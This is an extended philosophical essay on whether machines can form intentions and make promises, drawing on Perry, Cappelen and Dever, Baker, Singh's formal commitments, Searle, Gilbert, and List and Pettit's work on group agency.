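Perry used these cases to argue against the view that to believe something is simply to stand in a relation to a proposition, which is true or false for everyone alike. Philosophers often take the cases to show that nobody can act without "I" thoughts, which would support Baker's premise that forming an intention requires a first-person perspective. However, each of Perry's stories begins with somebody who is confused about who he is, where he is or what time it is. A first-person belief ends the confusion, but it does not follow that a person who was never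 confused needs one to act.

### François and the helpful god

Cappelen and Dever (2017), in *Action Without the First Person Perspective*, argue that a person may not need first-person thought to act. They compare two explanations of why François ducks under a table. In the first, he believes "François is about to be shot" and "I am François", and infers "I am about to be shot". He wants not to be shot and thinks that ducking will save him, so he ducks. The second explanation leaves out every "I". François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and believes that François will be safe if François ducks, so he ducks.

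Cappelen and Dever think the second explanation can be complete. They oppose the claim that impersonal explanations like this are *necessarily* incomplete because they lack an indexical component.

Other people in the room may also believe that François is about to be shot and want him to survive, yet only François ducks. Cappelen and Dever first explained this with their action inventory model. On this model, an agent forms various third-person intentions and has an inventory of actions it can perform. When an intention matches an item in the inventory, the agent acts. Otherwise the intention produces no action. The waiter may intend that François duck as firmly as François does, but François's ducking is not in the waiter's inventory. Cappelen and Dever now regret offering only this model, because readers took it for a theory of how people act. They meant it as a proof that action *could*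 work without first-person thought, and they think there are infinitely many other ways it could.

One of these arguments involves a god who causes everything that happens. When Jones wants a beer and believes there is beer in the fridge, the god sends him to the fridge. A helpful god sends François under the table as soon as he believes that François is in danger and wants François to be safe. A less helpful god waits until François also believes "I am François". Both gods are possible, and with the helpful god François can act without the extra belief. In another case, an absent-minded executive, Jeeve Stobs, cannot keep track of where he is or where his beers are. His assistants stay close by, and when he says "Beer!" one of them brings him a bottle. If he becomes too distracted to speak, they monitor his brain and respond to what he wants.

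François and Stobs may not be *acting* in these cases. If assistants read in a brain scan that Stobs wants to be in Palo Alto and carry him to a car, most people would say that somebody took him there. Cappelen and Dever reply that we could make the god less like another agent and more like a law of nature. They add that in human beings, unconscious systems do the assistants' job by turning a wish to lift a cup into muscle movements. To catch a fly ball, a baseball player has to run so that a certain mathematical quantity stays constant, but he needs no beliefs about that quantity. Likewise, an action may depend on the agent's location even if the agent has no thoughts about that location.

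Their robot, Robbie, avoids the difficulty about outside help. Robbie builds a map of its surroundings from cameras, microphones and satellite signals. The map includes Robbie only as one more object, labelled "R". To put a book on a table, the program finds the book nearest to R, runs the motors that close the distance between R and the book, and uses R's arms to move it. At this stage Robbie only carries out commands, so Cappelen and Dever also give it goals, in the form of target maps showing situations it tries to bring about. They challenge anyone who denies that Robbie is acting to say what is missing, without assuming that action requires an "I".

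The claim that impersonal explanations are *necessarily* incomplete covers every possible action, so a single possible agent that acts without first-person thought would refute it. Such an agent would not show that people generally act this way. Cappelen and Dever suspect that people often do, but they call this an armchair suspicion and say that only research on how human beings produce their actions could settle it. A single case also would not show that *every* kind of action is possible without first-person thought. Someone could accept the Robbie example and still hold that nobody can apologise, or take on a debt, without thinking "I".

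### Same beliefs, different actions

Three philosophers have tried to restore the requirement, and Cappelen and Dever answer each of them. Stephan Torre imagines that David's trousers catch fire while Susan is standing nearby. Both believe that David's trousers are on fire, but David drops to the ground and rolls, while Susan runs for the extinguisher. Torre concludes that David must have a belief that Susan lacks, which he would express as "My trousers are on fire." The action inventory offers another explanation, since only David can make David roll. To rule this out, Torre supposes that Susan, without knowing it, has a wireless link to the part of David's brain that controls his movements. She could now make him roll, but she would still run for the extinguisher.

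Cappelen and Dever accept that this could happen but deny that first-person beliefs explain it. People sometimes do things they do not believe they can do, as when an exhausted runner is sure she cannot finish an ultramarathon but keeps running and finishes. Suppose David does not believe he can roll either. According to Cappelen and Dever, he and Susan now have the same abilities and the same attitudes, first-person ones included, and still act differently. But David still believes "my trousers are on fire" and Susan does not, so their attitudes differ. In a later and better example, two people enter a race that each could run or skip through, and one runs while the other skips, simply from habit. This shows that people can act differently without differing in their beliefs, but it gives no reason to reject Torre's explanation of the fire. Still, even if Torre is right about the fire, he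 has shown only that one of two particular actions depended on a first-person belief.

In Dilip Ninan's example, A and B both believe that a bear is attacking A, and A curls up while B runs away. Only A can perform the action of A's curling up, but both can curl up, so Ninan asks why only A does. He assumes that people with the same beliefs and desires will, other things being equal, do the same thing. Cappelen and Dever reply that whether this is true depends on how one sorts actions. For instance, two people who share all their beliefs and desires will not always both do something *dangerous*, because one may be in a more dangerous place. Cappelen and Dever prefer the principle that people who share beliefs, desires and available actions will do the same thing.

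Cappelen and Dever add in a footnote that one could also group people by what they believe, leaving out which agent the belief specifies. A, who believes that a bear is attacking A, would then belong with anyone who believes the same about himself, and all of them would curl up. But first-person beliefs would produce exactly this pattern. Cappelen and Dever can say that the theorist does the grouping and that A need not think of himself in any special way. Even so, the theorist has to keep track of whether each belief is about the believer.

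José Luis Bermúdez argues more directly that an explanation leaves something out if somebody could have all the attitudes it lists and still not act. François could have every attitude in the impersonal explanation but believe that he is not François, and so stay where he was.

Cappelen and Dever point out that some impersonal explanations do not mention the agent at all. Herman sees that his daughter Nora is in danger, believes that she will be safe if the door is closed, and closes the door. These attitudes are not about Herman, so he cannot fail to recognise himself in them. Cappelen and Dever also think Bermúdez's standard would rule out nearly every explanation of action. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes the glass contains some. She would leave it alone if she believed that lifting it would cause the torture of everyone on earth, but we do not conclude that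 her reasoning needed a belief about torture to be complete. We assume normal conditions, and Cappelen and Dever think we can also assume that the agent is not confused about who she is.

Bermúdez also asks why someone would go to collect a raffle prize if it had never occurred to him that he might have won. Cappelen and Dever answer that people are not built to raise such questions without prompting, just as they do not wonder whether the hands in front of them are theirs. This is convincing about hands but less so about raffles, where a ticket holder has to find out whether the winning number is *his*, which is an ordinary question. A promise is more like the raffle case, because it singles out one party among several who could do the thing, and that party has to realise that it is the one.

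Cappelen and Dever themselves say that what counts as normal also depends on the agent. Human beings rarely forget who they are, but one of many copies of a language model may often have only the contents of its context window to identify itself by.

The dispute is still open. Cappelen and Dever take it as a good sign that their critics have all given different arguments, although a position with several faults would also attract different criticisms. In *Are There Essential Indexicals?* (2022), Perry argues that there are, at least in the sense he meant in 1979. In *Some comments on Revisiting the Essential Indexical*, María de Ponte calls Perry's reply to Cappelen and Dever "devastating". The two sides disagree partly because they make different claims. The thought "I am making a mess" can be indispensable for explaining why one confused shopper stopped, even if some possible agent never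 needs a first-person thought.

### Berkich on the second premise

In *Machine Intentions*, Berkich (2018) uses this line of thought against Baker. He accepts her first premise, that an agent must be able to form intentions. His main objection is to her second, that forming them requires a first-person perspective. His choice is partly tactical. Baker connects the first-person perspective with self-consciousness, and Berkich thinks it would be "daft" for an engineer to claim at this point that there is something it is like to be her robot. If intention does not require the perspective, the engineer does not have to make that claim.

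Baker rests her second premise on Castañeda's analysis of intending, which Berkich replaces with Donald Davidson's. According to Davidson, someone does one thing with the intention of doing another if she favours actions of the second kind and believes that by doing the first she will do the second, and if these attitudes cause her action in the right way. The last condition excludes flukes. Suppose Smith boards a plane marked "London" to fly to London, England. The plane is bound for London, Ontario, but a hijacker diverts it to England without Smith's noticing. Smith's attitudes caused him to board, but he reached England only by accident.

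Davidson's conditions do not mention the first person. Baker could reply that it is implicit in the belief, since Smith has to believe that *he himself* will get to London. Berkich answers that it is enough for Smith to believe this *of* the person who is in fact Smith. A machine could do that by representing itself, without being self-conscious.

Perry's paper contains an objection to this answer. While he was still following the trail, Perry could have seen a man in a mirror and believed that the man was making a mess, without realizing that the man was himself. He would then have kept walking. So a belief about the person who happens to be oneself does not always lead to the right action. Berkich's next point, that forming an intention is "transparent", is a better reply. He simply believes that doing A will bring about B, and does A, just as Herman closed the door for Nora. Such a belief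 does not include a subject, so there is nobody in it to misidentify.

Berkich also imagines a caveman, Thog, who sees a sabre-toothed tiger. If Thog had to think "I shall climb this tree" before he climbed it, he would lose time he needs to escape. But Castañeda requires only that Thog be *disposed* to think it, and he could have that disposition while he climbs.

Berkich's example of a machine that comes close to meeting Davidson's conditions is the pair of Mars rovers, Spirit and Opportunity. Mission control chose the destination, and the rovers mapped the ground, compared routes by their slopes and obstacles, and drove. He calls this the crudest sort of intention and admits that someone would still have to show that a computer can have beliefs and desires. The analysis he borrows also explains the intention *with which* someone is acting now, whereas Anna's intention on Monday is about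 Friday. Her intention has to last through the week, and something has to determine when she may drop it.

### A goal that lasts until Friday

Cohen and Levesque supply an account of this. Their formal theory takes an agent's beliefs and goals as given and defines intention from them. An agent *x* has a persistent goal that *p*, relative to a reason *q*, when:

1. *x* has the goal that *p* become true later;
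2. *x* believes that *p* is not true yet;
3. *x* keeps the goal until it believes that *p* is true, or that *p* will never be true, or that *q* no longer holds.

To intend an action is then to have a persistent goal of performing it right after believing that one is about to. The prior belief excludes actions that the agent performs by accident. In *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, Rao and Georgeff (1991) call an agent fanatically committed if it gives up a goal only when it believes the goal has been achieved or cannot be. If the agent can also give up the goal when its reason for having it no longer holds, the commitment is "relativized".

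Suppose a simple program is to remind Ben about his book on Friday. Here *p* is that Ben has received a reminder by the end of Friday, and *q* is that he still wants one. Saying that the program "believes" something means only that it has stored an entry that affects what it does next. On Monday it stores the goal, the reason and the deadline, along with an entry that Ben has had no reminder yet. On Friday morning it sends a message, the mail server confirms delivery, and the program marks the goal as achieved.

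If the message bounces, *p* is still false but not yet impossible, so the program keeps the goal and tries a text message. If that fails as well, *p* becomes impossible at midnight, and the program marks the goal as missed. If Ben writes on Wednesday that Anna has already brought the book and he needs no reminder, *q* is false and the program withdraws the goal, whereas a fanatically committed program would remind him anyway.

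The program therefore detects success and failure and distinguishes both from a change of circumstances, although no entry contains "I" or anything that functions as "I". The theorist uses the letter *x* to state the definition, but the program does not need to store it. The program can even distinguish carrying out its plan from the same result coming about in another way. If Ben's sister reminds him first, the outbox contains no sent message. Keshet counts recognising success or failure as one mark of real commitment, and a few stored entries are enough to do this for a plan like this one.

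### Two machines and one report

The reminder program never has to check whether a task is its own, because it stores no one else's. A hypothetical company, by contrast, keeps a shared record of work to be done, which includes the line "Unit 7 sends the report on Friday." At first the company has only one machine that can send reports. On Friday the machine reads the line, finds "send the report" among the things it can do, and sends it. It can treat "Unit 7" as a meaningless label. The action inventory is enough here, and would still be enough if there were ten machines, as long as only one of them could send this report.

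Then the company makes an exact copy of the machine. Both machines read the same line, have the same goals and can send the same report. By Cappelen and Dever's own principle, agents that share beliefs, desires and available actions should do the same thing, so on Friday either both machines send a report or neither does. Adding detail to the record will not help. Even if it listed every machine's location and history, and both machines stored all of it, neither could tell which entry was about itself. They are like Perry's campers, who agree about everything in the guidebook but do not know where they are.

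The obvious remedy is to give each machine a name. The company stores "Unit 7" in a file on one machine and "Unit 8" in the same place on the other, and changes the program to read the local file and send the report only if the name there matches the record. Only one report is then sent, provided the name is stored somewhere that isn't copied, such as in the hardware. Otherwise the next copy will also be Unit 7.

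Baker might object that the tag leaves the same problem in place. To use the tag, a machine has to know that the tag is its own, and "the machine with this tag is Unit 7" is one more third-person sentence. But like the robot with the low battery, the program does not have to identify a machine before it acts, because the instruction to read the local file can reach only one file. The same line of code gives "Unit 7" on one machine and "Unit 8" on the other, much as "I" refers to a different person depending on who says it. The wiring determines which machine's file is read, so the program does not need a thought like the one Perry's shopper needed to identify himself.

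Baker would presumably say that a machine reading its own tag has no more first-person thought than a refrigerator defrosting itself. If she is right, a machine can find out which of two tasks is its own, and carry it out, without such a thought. The task then does not require a first-person perspective, and her second premise needs other support. If reading the tag does count as a first-person thought, however minimal, her third premise, that machines lack the perspective, is false. Baker can still reply that the machine does not send the report intentionally, but she would then have to explain what the action lacks without just repeating that there is no "I" in it.

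A name tag has limits. Suppose the line had read, "The unit that took Ben's call on Monday sends the report." The tag would be useless, and the machine would have to search its logs for the call and conclude that it had taken the call itself. A technician may also have attached the wrong tag, which would show only in a mismatch between the logs and the name. A person who loses her name can often recover by using other clues, as Anna did when she recognised her handwriting.

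Perry's later work *On Knowing Who I Am* (2023) helps to explain the difference. It retells Castañeda's story of a soldier, here named Elwood Fritchey, who performs heroic deeds in a battle and then loses his memory through an injury. Like J. Johnson on the sheep farm, he could read about his own exploits in a newspaper without recognising them. Yet he would still scratch his own nose when it itched. Perry calls ways of finding things out "self-informative" if they normally tell a person about himself, as an itch does, and ways of acting "self-effecting" if they normally affect the person who acts, as scratching does. Fritchey still has both, but he has lost the connection between them and the name in the newspaper. A tag gives a machine that connection for one name, fixed in advance, whereas someone who can keep promises in ordinary life can make it for descriptions that nobody anticipated.

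The company could also do without tags and let either copy send the report. Each copy would first try to reserve the task, and the first to ask would get the reservation. Each copy would still have to receive its own answer, "granted" or "refused", and not the other's. The company gets its report, but nobody has determined which copy was Unit 7. This is hardly a defect if only the result matters. In *On Acting Together*, Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990) propose a definition of a group's joint commitment to a goal that requires team members to care about how the whole effort is going. But if the record assigns a debt to Unit 7 and the other copy happens to send the report, that copy has done what Anna's flatmate did with the book.

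### Which standpoint an agent can do without

These arguments bear mainly on self-locating thought. They give good reason to think that an agent can act, and can carry out a plan over several days, without thinking of itself as itself. A narrower requirement remains. When a task belongs to one of several agents that could each perform it, something must connect the right agent to the task. If that connection has to hold under unfamiliar descriptions, the agent needs an ability much like Anna's. This requirement concerns what a system can do, and engineers can try to meet it.

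The arguments do not address a felt point of view, a subject Berkich deliberately avoids. Robbie would work the same way whether or not it felt anything. In a passage from her later account, which Berkich quotes, Baker describes a dog that wants a bone, remembers where it is buried and digs there. The dog is at the centre of its world but has no concept of itself. Baker could therefore give up the demand for "I" thoughts and still deny that Robbie acts intentionally, on the ground that the dog is conscious and Robbie is not. A critic would then have to argue about consciousness, which the dispute over indexicals was supposed to make unnecessary.

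It is harder to say whether the program owns its commitments. When the reminder program withdraws its goal because Ben no longer wants the message, it responds to a relevant consideration, which is a thin version of revising a commitment for a reason. But its designer chose that consideration in advance. If Ben complains on Saturday that he did still want the reminder, the program has an entry marked "withdrawn" but no way to consider whether he is right. Keshet's argument starts from the ability to acknowledge and repudiate commitments, so showing that intention does not need "I" would do little to weaken it. The third condition for a persistent goal also allows the agent to drop a goal whenever it believes that the reason for it no longer holds, which suits Anna's private plans but not her promise to Ben.

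## Promises as a social status

A promise can bind even someone who never intended to keep it. Suppose Anna borrows Ben's book and says "I promise to bring it back on Friday", but has already decided to keep the book. Ben can still demand it on Friday, just as he could if she had been honest. Anna can't defend herself by saying that she was lying when she promised. If she could, people could escape their promises by making them dishonestly.

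Anna's lying promise shows that a person can promise without intending to perform. This undermines the simple argument that machines cannot promise because promising requires that intention and machines have no intentions. But Anna had many other intentions, and philosophers disagree about how many of them a promise requires.

### What the liar still intends

In *Speech Acts* (1969), Searle gave conditions for a sincere promise. Ogleznev (2019), in *Is Searlean Insincere Promise a Speech Act?*, sets out all nine. Applied to Anna, they are roughly these:

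1. Anna and Ben can speak to and understand each other normally.
2. Anna expresses a proposition in what she says.
3. The proposition is about a future action of hers.
4. Ben would rather she did it than not, and she believes this.
5. It is not obvious to both of them that she would do it anyway.
6. She intends to do it.
7. She intends her words to put her under an obligation to do it.
8. She intends Ben to believe that 6 and 7 hold, because he recognises that she wants him to believe it and knows what such words conventionally mean.
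9. The rules of their language make her sentence the right one to use, sincerely, exactly when 1 to 8 hold.

The lying Anna fails only condition 6. Searle thinks she has still promised, because she *purports* to have the intention. For such cases he replaces condition 6 with a weaker one, that she intends her words to make her responsible for intending to return the book. He keeps condition 7, which he treats as the essential one because the point of a promise is that the speaker undertakes an obligation. So the liar must still intend Ben to take her as bound. A machine with no intentions would fail conditions 6, 7 and 8, so on Searle's account the lying promise doesn't show that such a machine could promise.

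Ogleznev thinks Searle should have kept condition 6. He finds it unclear how being responsible for intending something relates to being obligated to do it, and he concludes that an insincere promise is not a promise at all. One of his examples is a husband who promises the same evening to his wife and to his friends. But it seems more natural to say that the husband owes the evening to both and can give it to only one, so someone will have a complaint whatever he does. If Ogleznev were right, the people the husband stood up could complain that he deceived them, but not that he broke a promise.

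These complaints are different because Anna deceived Ben about her plans on Monday and fails to do what she owes him on Friday. Marsili argues in *Lying by promising* that saying "I promise that I will" can also count as asserting that one will, which is how an insincere promise can be a lie. If Anna changes her mind and brings the book on Friday, she has kept her promise but still lied on Monday, because whether she lied, unlike whether she kept her promise, depends on what was in her mind when she spoke.

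Ogleznev has a better case against Searle's claim to have described promising in general. The linguist Inge Egner studied promises in some West African cultures, drawing on the Koma of rural Ghana. Someone there who receives an invitation may answer "I will come to the ceremony" when both sides know that he won't, because refusing openly would suggest that he did not care about the relationship. Nobody expects him, and nobody later accuses him of breaking his word. Whether the words bind him therefore depends partly on how both sides understand them. The same may be true of a chatbot that writes "I'll remind you" in a product with no timer. A user who knows there is no timer can take the sentence as a courtesy, but one who doesn't will probably rely on it.

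### Binding oneself by expressing a resolution

Liberman (2020), in *The Mental States First Theory of Promising*, argues that even someone who promises insincerely is obligated to keep the promise. Her argument has three premises. First, a person who promises to do something expresses a *resolution* to do it, on condition that the other party accepts. Second, such a resolution commits the person who has it, rationally and morally, unless she has a good excuse. Third, anyone who publicly expresses a state of mind must act as that state would require, whether or not she is in it. The promiser must therefore keep her promise even if she never resolved to.

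Liberman uses "resolution" to mean an intention that is especially resistant to revision. An ordinary intention would be too weak. If a friend says "I promise to come to your band's show, though I may change my plans if I get a better offer", she hasn't promised anything, even though she currently intends to come. Liberman says she cannot fully defend the third premise, but she gives evidence for it. People cannot read minds, so it would be unfair to expect Ben to work out which of Anna's promises are genuine. Other speech acts seem to follow the same rule. A student who apologises for using his phone in class, only because he fears for his grade, has still committed himself to putting it away next time.

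Despite its name, then, the theory does not require the promiser to have the mental state. The state explains the obligation by settling what the speaker owes, but a person incurs the obligation by expressing the state. This might seem to allow machines to make promises, since Ben cannot see inside a chatbot any more than he can see inside Anna, and he has the same need to take its words at face value.

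Liberman makes it harder for a machine to promise by requiring a promiser to recognise that she is making a promise, as someone who makes a gift has to know that she is giving something away. It is also doubtful that a machine that could never resolve to do anything could express a resolution, even insincerely. Anna can pretend to have resolved because she is the kind of being that resolves, but such a machine might only be producing the words that people use to express a resolution. Ben's reliance would then be a reason to hold somebody to those words, but not necessarily the machine.

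The lying promise shows that someone can make a promise without intending to keep it, but it gives no example of a promiser who is incapable of intentions.

### Attributing, acknowledging, demanding

Robert Brandom goes further in separating commitments from what is in a person's head. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he describes conversation as a kind of scorekeeping, in which each participant keeps track of what the others have committed themselves to and what they are entitled to say. To *attribute* a commitment to Anna is to treat her as having it. She *undertakes* one by doing something that makes it appropriate for others to attribute it to her, and *acknowledges* it by attributing it to herself. Brandom illustrates the difference with the eighteenth-century custom of taking the queen's shilling. A man who accepted the coin from a recruiting officer had enlisted, and recruiters offered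 it in taverns to drinkers who had run out of money. These men undertook a commitment without acknowledging it, since they learned only the next morning that they had enlisted.

The lying Anna is in a similar position, except that she knew what the words meant. Ben attributes a debt to her, and she gave him the right to do so. She has the debt whether or not she acknowledges it herself.

However, Brandom does not think we can attribute commitments to just anything. A parrot could learn to squawk "That's red" as reliably as a person whenever someone shows it a red card, but Brandom denies that it would be claiming anything, because it does not understand that red things are coloured or that what is red is not green. He holds a similar view of commitments to act. In *Action Norms and Practical Reasoning*, he writes that someone who intends to put a ball through a hoop must know what it is to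 do so, and therefore what has to be true for the intention to succeed. The drinker who took the shilling did not know that he was enlisting, but he could have understood an explanation the next morning.

Laurier (2009), in *Making "Reasons" Explicit*, argues that Brandom's commitments cannot be analogous to obligations, although Brandom says they are, and doubts that they are normative at all. A person who believes that all her cousins are left-handed is committed to believing that her cousin Tom is, but she does not owe that belief to Tom or to anyone else. Ben can use Brandom's scorekeeping to work out what follows from Anna's words, but it is harder to explain in those terms why Ben, rather than anyone else who heard them, gets to insist.

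According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stephen Darwall counts promises among the transactions in which people use an authority they already have to make claims and demands on one another. Even before Anna promises, Ben has the authority to turn her promise down, as he could turn down a gift. If he accepts, he also gains the authority to demand the book. Darwall thinks such authority presupposes that the debtor can hold *herself* to the obligation, an idea he takes from the seventeenth-century jurist Samuel Pufendorf in *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006). If she cannot, others can at most give her an incentive. For example, Ben can make a goose leave his garden by shouting at it, but the shouting gives the goose only an incentive to leave, not an obligation.

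For Margaret Gilbert, a promise is a *joint* commitment, unlike a decision, which Anna can make and reverse alone. Anna and Ben each openly express readiness to endorse, as a body, a plan on which Anna returns the book. Once it is common knowledge that both have done so, they are jointly committed to that plan, and neither can rescind the commitment without the other. This explains why Anna cannot release herself. It also implies, as Gilbert accepts, that Ben takes on an obligation. If Anna promises to phone him and he takes his phone off the hook, she can complain. Critics who follow the philosopher Adolf Reinach object that Anna alone makes the promise and Ben only receives it. Nick Leonard objects that joint commitments require sophisticated states of mind, and that one can make promises to small children who lack them.

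Leonard's point about the people who receive promises also bears on those who make them. Gilbert insists that a commitment is a normative state, not a psychological one, but the readiness that creates it is a state of the will. Darwall's debtor must be able to hold herself to a demand. Both accounts require Anna to be the sort of being that can take part in the arrangement, though neither requires her to have meant to return the book. A critic of machine promises can therefore shift the objection from an AI system's intentions to its capacity to take part.

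### Recording a commitment without looking inside

Computer scientists had a practical reason to leave minds out of it. In an electronic market, one company's program may have to deal with programs written by its competitors, whose inner workings it cannot inspect. Munindar Singh argued that it was no use defining a program's commitments by its beliefs and intentions, as theories built on persistent goals do, if nobody outside could check them. In *An Ontology for Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (1999), he treats a commitment as a relation between parties, which they can follow through the messages they exchange. In a form that he and others later used, it has four parts:

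C(debtor, creditor, condition, action)

Anna's promise might be written as C(Anna, Ben, Ben is at home on Friday, Anna returns the book). If Ben is out all Friday, the condition never comes true and Anna has violated nothing. If he is at home, she owes him the book unconditionally, and she violates the commitment if she hasn't returned it by the end of the day. Before the day ends, the parties can change the commitment in several ways.

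| Step | Who takes it | In Anna's case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Create | Debtor | On Monday Anna tells Ben she will bring the book on Friday if he is at home. |
| Discharge | Debtor | Anna hands Ben the book. |
| Cancel | Debtor | On Wednesday Anna tells Ben she won't be bringing it. |
| Release | Creditor | Ben tells Anna she can keep the book. |
| Delegate | Debtor, with a new debtor | Anna's flatmate agrees to take over, and now owes Ben the book. |

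Singh also lets the creditor assign the claim to someone else, as when Ben asks Anna to give the book to his sister, and lets a group that both parties belong to release the debtor.

The model distinguishes cancelling from releasing, although both end the commitment. If Anna cancels on Wednesday, she has, in ordinary terms, broken her promise. In Singh's account, further commitments determine when a debtor may cancel and what she must do if she does. For instance, Anna might have to give a day's notice or buy Ben another copy. Delegation is also more complicated in ordinary life than in the table. Ben might reply that he lent the book to Anna, not to her flatmate, and still expects her to return it.

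Whether the commitment is discharged also depends on how the action is written. The flatmate who returned the book by chance while tidying up has discharged the commitment if the action is written as "Ben has the book", but not if it is written as "Anna returns the book". Searle would also require Anna's intention to cause the return, but the programs in Singh's market cannot observe intentions.

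A program that kept such records could show at any moment who owes what to whom, and experimenters can ask a language model the same questions, such as who may release it from a promise. But the formal model of commitments doesn't restrict who or what can be a debtor. "C(vending machine 12, Ben, Ben pays two pounds, the machine gives him crisps)" is as well formed as Anna's promise, and the software would correctly report a violation if Ben paid and the crisps got stuck.

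### A vending machine and a dog

Some statuses require nothing of the things that have them. A banknote is legal tender and a church can be a protected building without doing anything. If being a debtor were like that, people could make a vending machine a debtor just by agreeing that it was one. But when a machine takes Ben's two pounds and gives him no crisps, he rings the number on the front to get his money back. The machine can take money and release crisps, but nothing it can do would count as admitting or disputing that it owes him crisps or a refund. Calling it the debtor would only be a way of describing someone else's debt.

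A dog comes closer to being able to owe someone something. Suppose a dog has learned to bring in the newspaper and one morning leaves it on the lawn. Its owner may scold it, and it may look guilty. It has feelings, a memory and, on Baker's later view, a rudimentary first-person perspective. It may even satisfy Brandom's requirement for a very simple intention, since it seems to know what it is for the paper to be indoors. But it gives no sign of understanding that its owner could release it from an obligation. If he says "Leave it today", he has given it a different command, and the dog cannot tell this from his giving up a claim to something it owed him. It also cannot argue that the paper never came. So the dog does not owe its owner the paper, even though it has a felt point of view.

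This counts against the idea, which few people hold, that experience is enough for commitment. Testing the more popular idea that experience is necessary requires looking at a debtor that has no experience of its own.

### Debtors made of people

Companies, universities and states regularly make promises. A government may repay bonds that earlier governments issued before any of its current ministers were born. Lawyers can explain much of this by saying that the law treats a company as a person for certain purposes, but this description might only be a convenient way to talk about the obligations of shareholders and staff.

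Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that a well-organised group can be an agent in its own right. On their account, an agent represents how things are, has goals, and acts on its representations to achieve those goals. A group can meet these conditions, and its judgements can differ from those of every member. Suppose an author claims that a small publisher with three directors owes her a reprint. The company owes her one if it promised it, if the first edition has sold out, and if she sent her corrections on time. One director thinks the company never promised, another thinks there are copies left in the warehouse, and the third thinks the corrections came late. Each accepts the other two points, so all three believe that the company owes her nothing. Yet each point has a two-to-one majority in her favour. If the directors' rule is to vote on the points and accept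 what follows, the company concludes that it owes her the reprint.

The company might have good reason for such a rule. It has already told its bank that the edition sold out and told the author that it received her corrections, and it cannot do business if it contradicts its earlier statements whenever a vote goes against them. List and Pettit argue that a group which has to stay consistent over time cannot always adopt the majority view of its members on each question. They also argue that a group is fit to be held responsible when it faces a choice that matters morally, can judge its options in those terms, and has control over which one it takes. They think many organisations qualify.

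The publisher appears to have two of the three kinds of standpoint. It can admit the debt, contest it in court, or apologise and pay, and it does these things for reasons, so it has ownership as earlier sections defined it. It also has to work out which debts are its own. If it has merged with another firm, a claim against "the publisher of the 1998 atlas" may turn out to be a claim against it. But few people think there is something it is like to be the publisher, beyond what it is like to be its directors, and List has argued elsewhere that existing groups are probably not conscious in their own right.

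In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), List compares AI systems with organisations, since both can be goal-directed agents that are not human beings. He tentatively argues that AI systems, like companies, could under certain conditions be responsible agents and have limited rights and legal personhood. He recommends that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if engineers have built them to function as *moral* agents, or if some arrangement transfers liability to someone else. He thinks consciousness might strengthen a system's claim to moral status, but he does not make it a condition of responsibility.

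The natural objection is that a company, unlike a language model, has people in it. When the publisher apologises to the author, the person who writes the letter knows what an apology is and may feel embarrassed. Perhaps the staff supply the first-person standpoint, and the company only seems to have one of its own.

The reprint makes the simplest form of this objection harder to maintain. Nobody in the company believes that it owes the reprint, so its acknowledgement of that debt cannot come from a belief that a director already had. The staff can also change completely between the promise and the day it falls due. But the objector can argue more carefully that each director understands what it is to promise and to owe, even if none of them thinks the company owes the reprint. The voting rule combines people's judgements, and no voting rule can produce a judgement from three directors who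 are incapable of judging anything. The example therefore shows that a debtor need not be a single conscious subject, and that its commitments need not match those of any subject inside it, but not that a debtor could contain no conscious subjects at all.

To get that far, one would have to say which part of the directors' contribution depends on their being conscious. They read the contract, check the warehouse figures, and see that a late correction would defeat the claim. A functionalist will say that the company needs nothing more from them, and that software could replace them if it did this equally well. Baker and Keshet would say that once the last director left, the company's votes would mean nothing except to the people outside. The case of organisations clarifies their dispute without settling it, but anyone who says that commitment obviously requires a felt point of view has to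 explain why it is enough for the consciousness to belong to someone else.

Joseph Raz, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, thinks institutions can have the power to bind themselves, but that its value needs a somewhat different explanation than it does for people, who use promises to shape their own lives. A publisher makes promises because authors and printers need to be able to plan. If that is reason enough to let publishers bind themselves, it might be a reason to let some machines do so, provided they could pay when things went wrong. Unlike a publisher, a chatbot normally has no money that an author could sue for.

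### Machines that speak for someone

In *(How) Can robots make commitments?* (2014), John Michael and Alessandro Salice discuss the possibility of designing robots that make commitments, are motivated to honour them, and expect others to be motivated as well. The last requirement means that a robot can be owed a commitment as well as owe one. If it is carrying one end of a table and the person at the other end wanders off, it should presumably do something. But an engineer can meet a requirement like "is motivated" in quite different ways. A robot might simply give a high priority to tasks it has announced, and it could do this without understanding that its partner could excuse it from them.

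Mitchell Green and Jan Michel, in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), ask whether machines can perform speech acts, and avoid crediting them with intentions. They think machines uncontroversially do what they call verbal signalling, which is conveying information in words, as when a car announces "Fuel low". A speech act requires more, and on their account people supply the rest. A person can perform a speech act through a recording, through a proxy, or conditionally on something that has yet to happen. Green and Michel propose that an artificial speaker characteristically acts as a proxy for the humans who created it. On a view like this, if a parcel company's chatbot writes "We'll refund you if it's late", the company has promised, just as it would have if a clerk had signed a letter. In Singh's terms, the chatbot creates the commitment, but the company is the debtor. This leaves open whether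 a court would agree.

This fits the parcel company well because somebody there decided on a refund policy. It fits less well when a chatbot promises something that nobody at the company has thought of, such as that it will personally go through a customer's late father's letters every Sunday. No sensible company would intend to promise in advance whatever its chatbot might come to promise, and the customer may not have thought he was dealing with the company at all. Green and Michel themselves doubt that their strategy covers speech acts in general.

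Promises of that kind again raise the question of whether the machine could answer for them itself. *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI* (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026) argues that an AI system can be accountable if it is committed strongly enough to the relevant norms. Conforming to the norms is not necessary for accountability, since a person who breaks a norm she is committed to can be blamed for it. Nor is it sufficient, because a system that complies without being committed deserves no praise. A faulty thermostat, for example, calls for repair rather than blame. Following Akeel Bilgrami, Fleig-Goldstein says that a committed agent must be prepared to criticise itself or accept criticism when it falls short, and to try to do better.

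Fleig-Goldstein thinks researchers have no reliable way to read beliefs off a model's internal states, so he looks for a test in behaviour. He proposes *meta-reflection*, the capacity to keep performing as well as one's resources allow by changing one's strategy when one's internal limits change. Suppose a chatbot has agreed to send Ben a reminder on Friday and is relying on the conversation in its context window. On Wednesday it learns that the window will shrink and Monday's messages will drop out. A system with meta-reflection towards sending the reminder would write itself a note or set a timer. A system that had only picked up the habit of sending reminders mentioned in its window would carry on as before, and Ben would not get his reminder. Fleig-Goldstein claims that meta-reflection is necessary and sufficient for a commitment to a norm, and that a commitment is stronger the more such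 limits a system can cope with.
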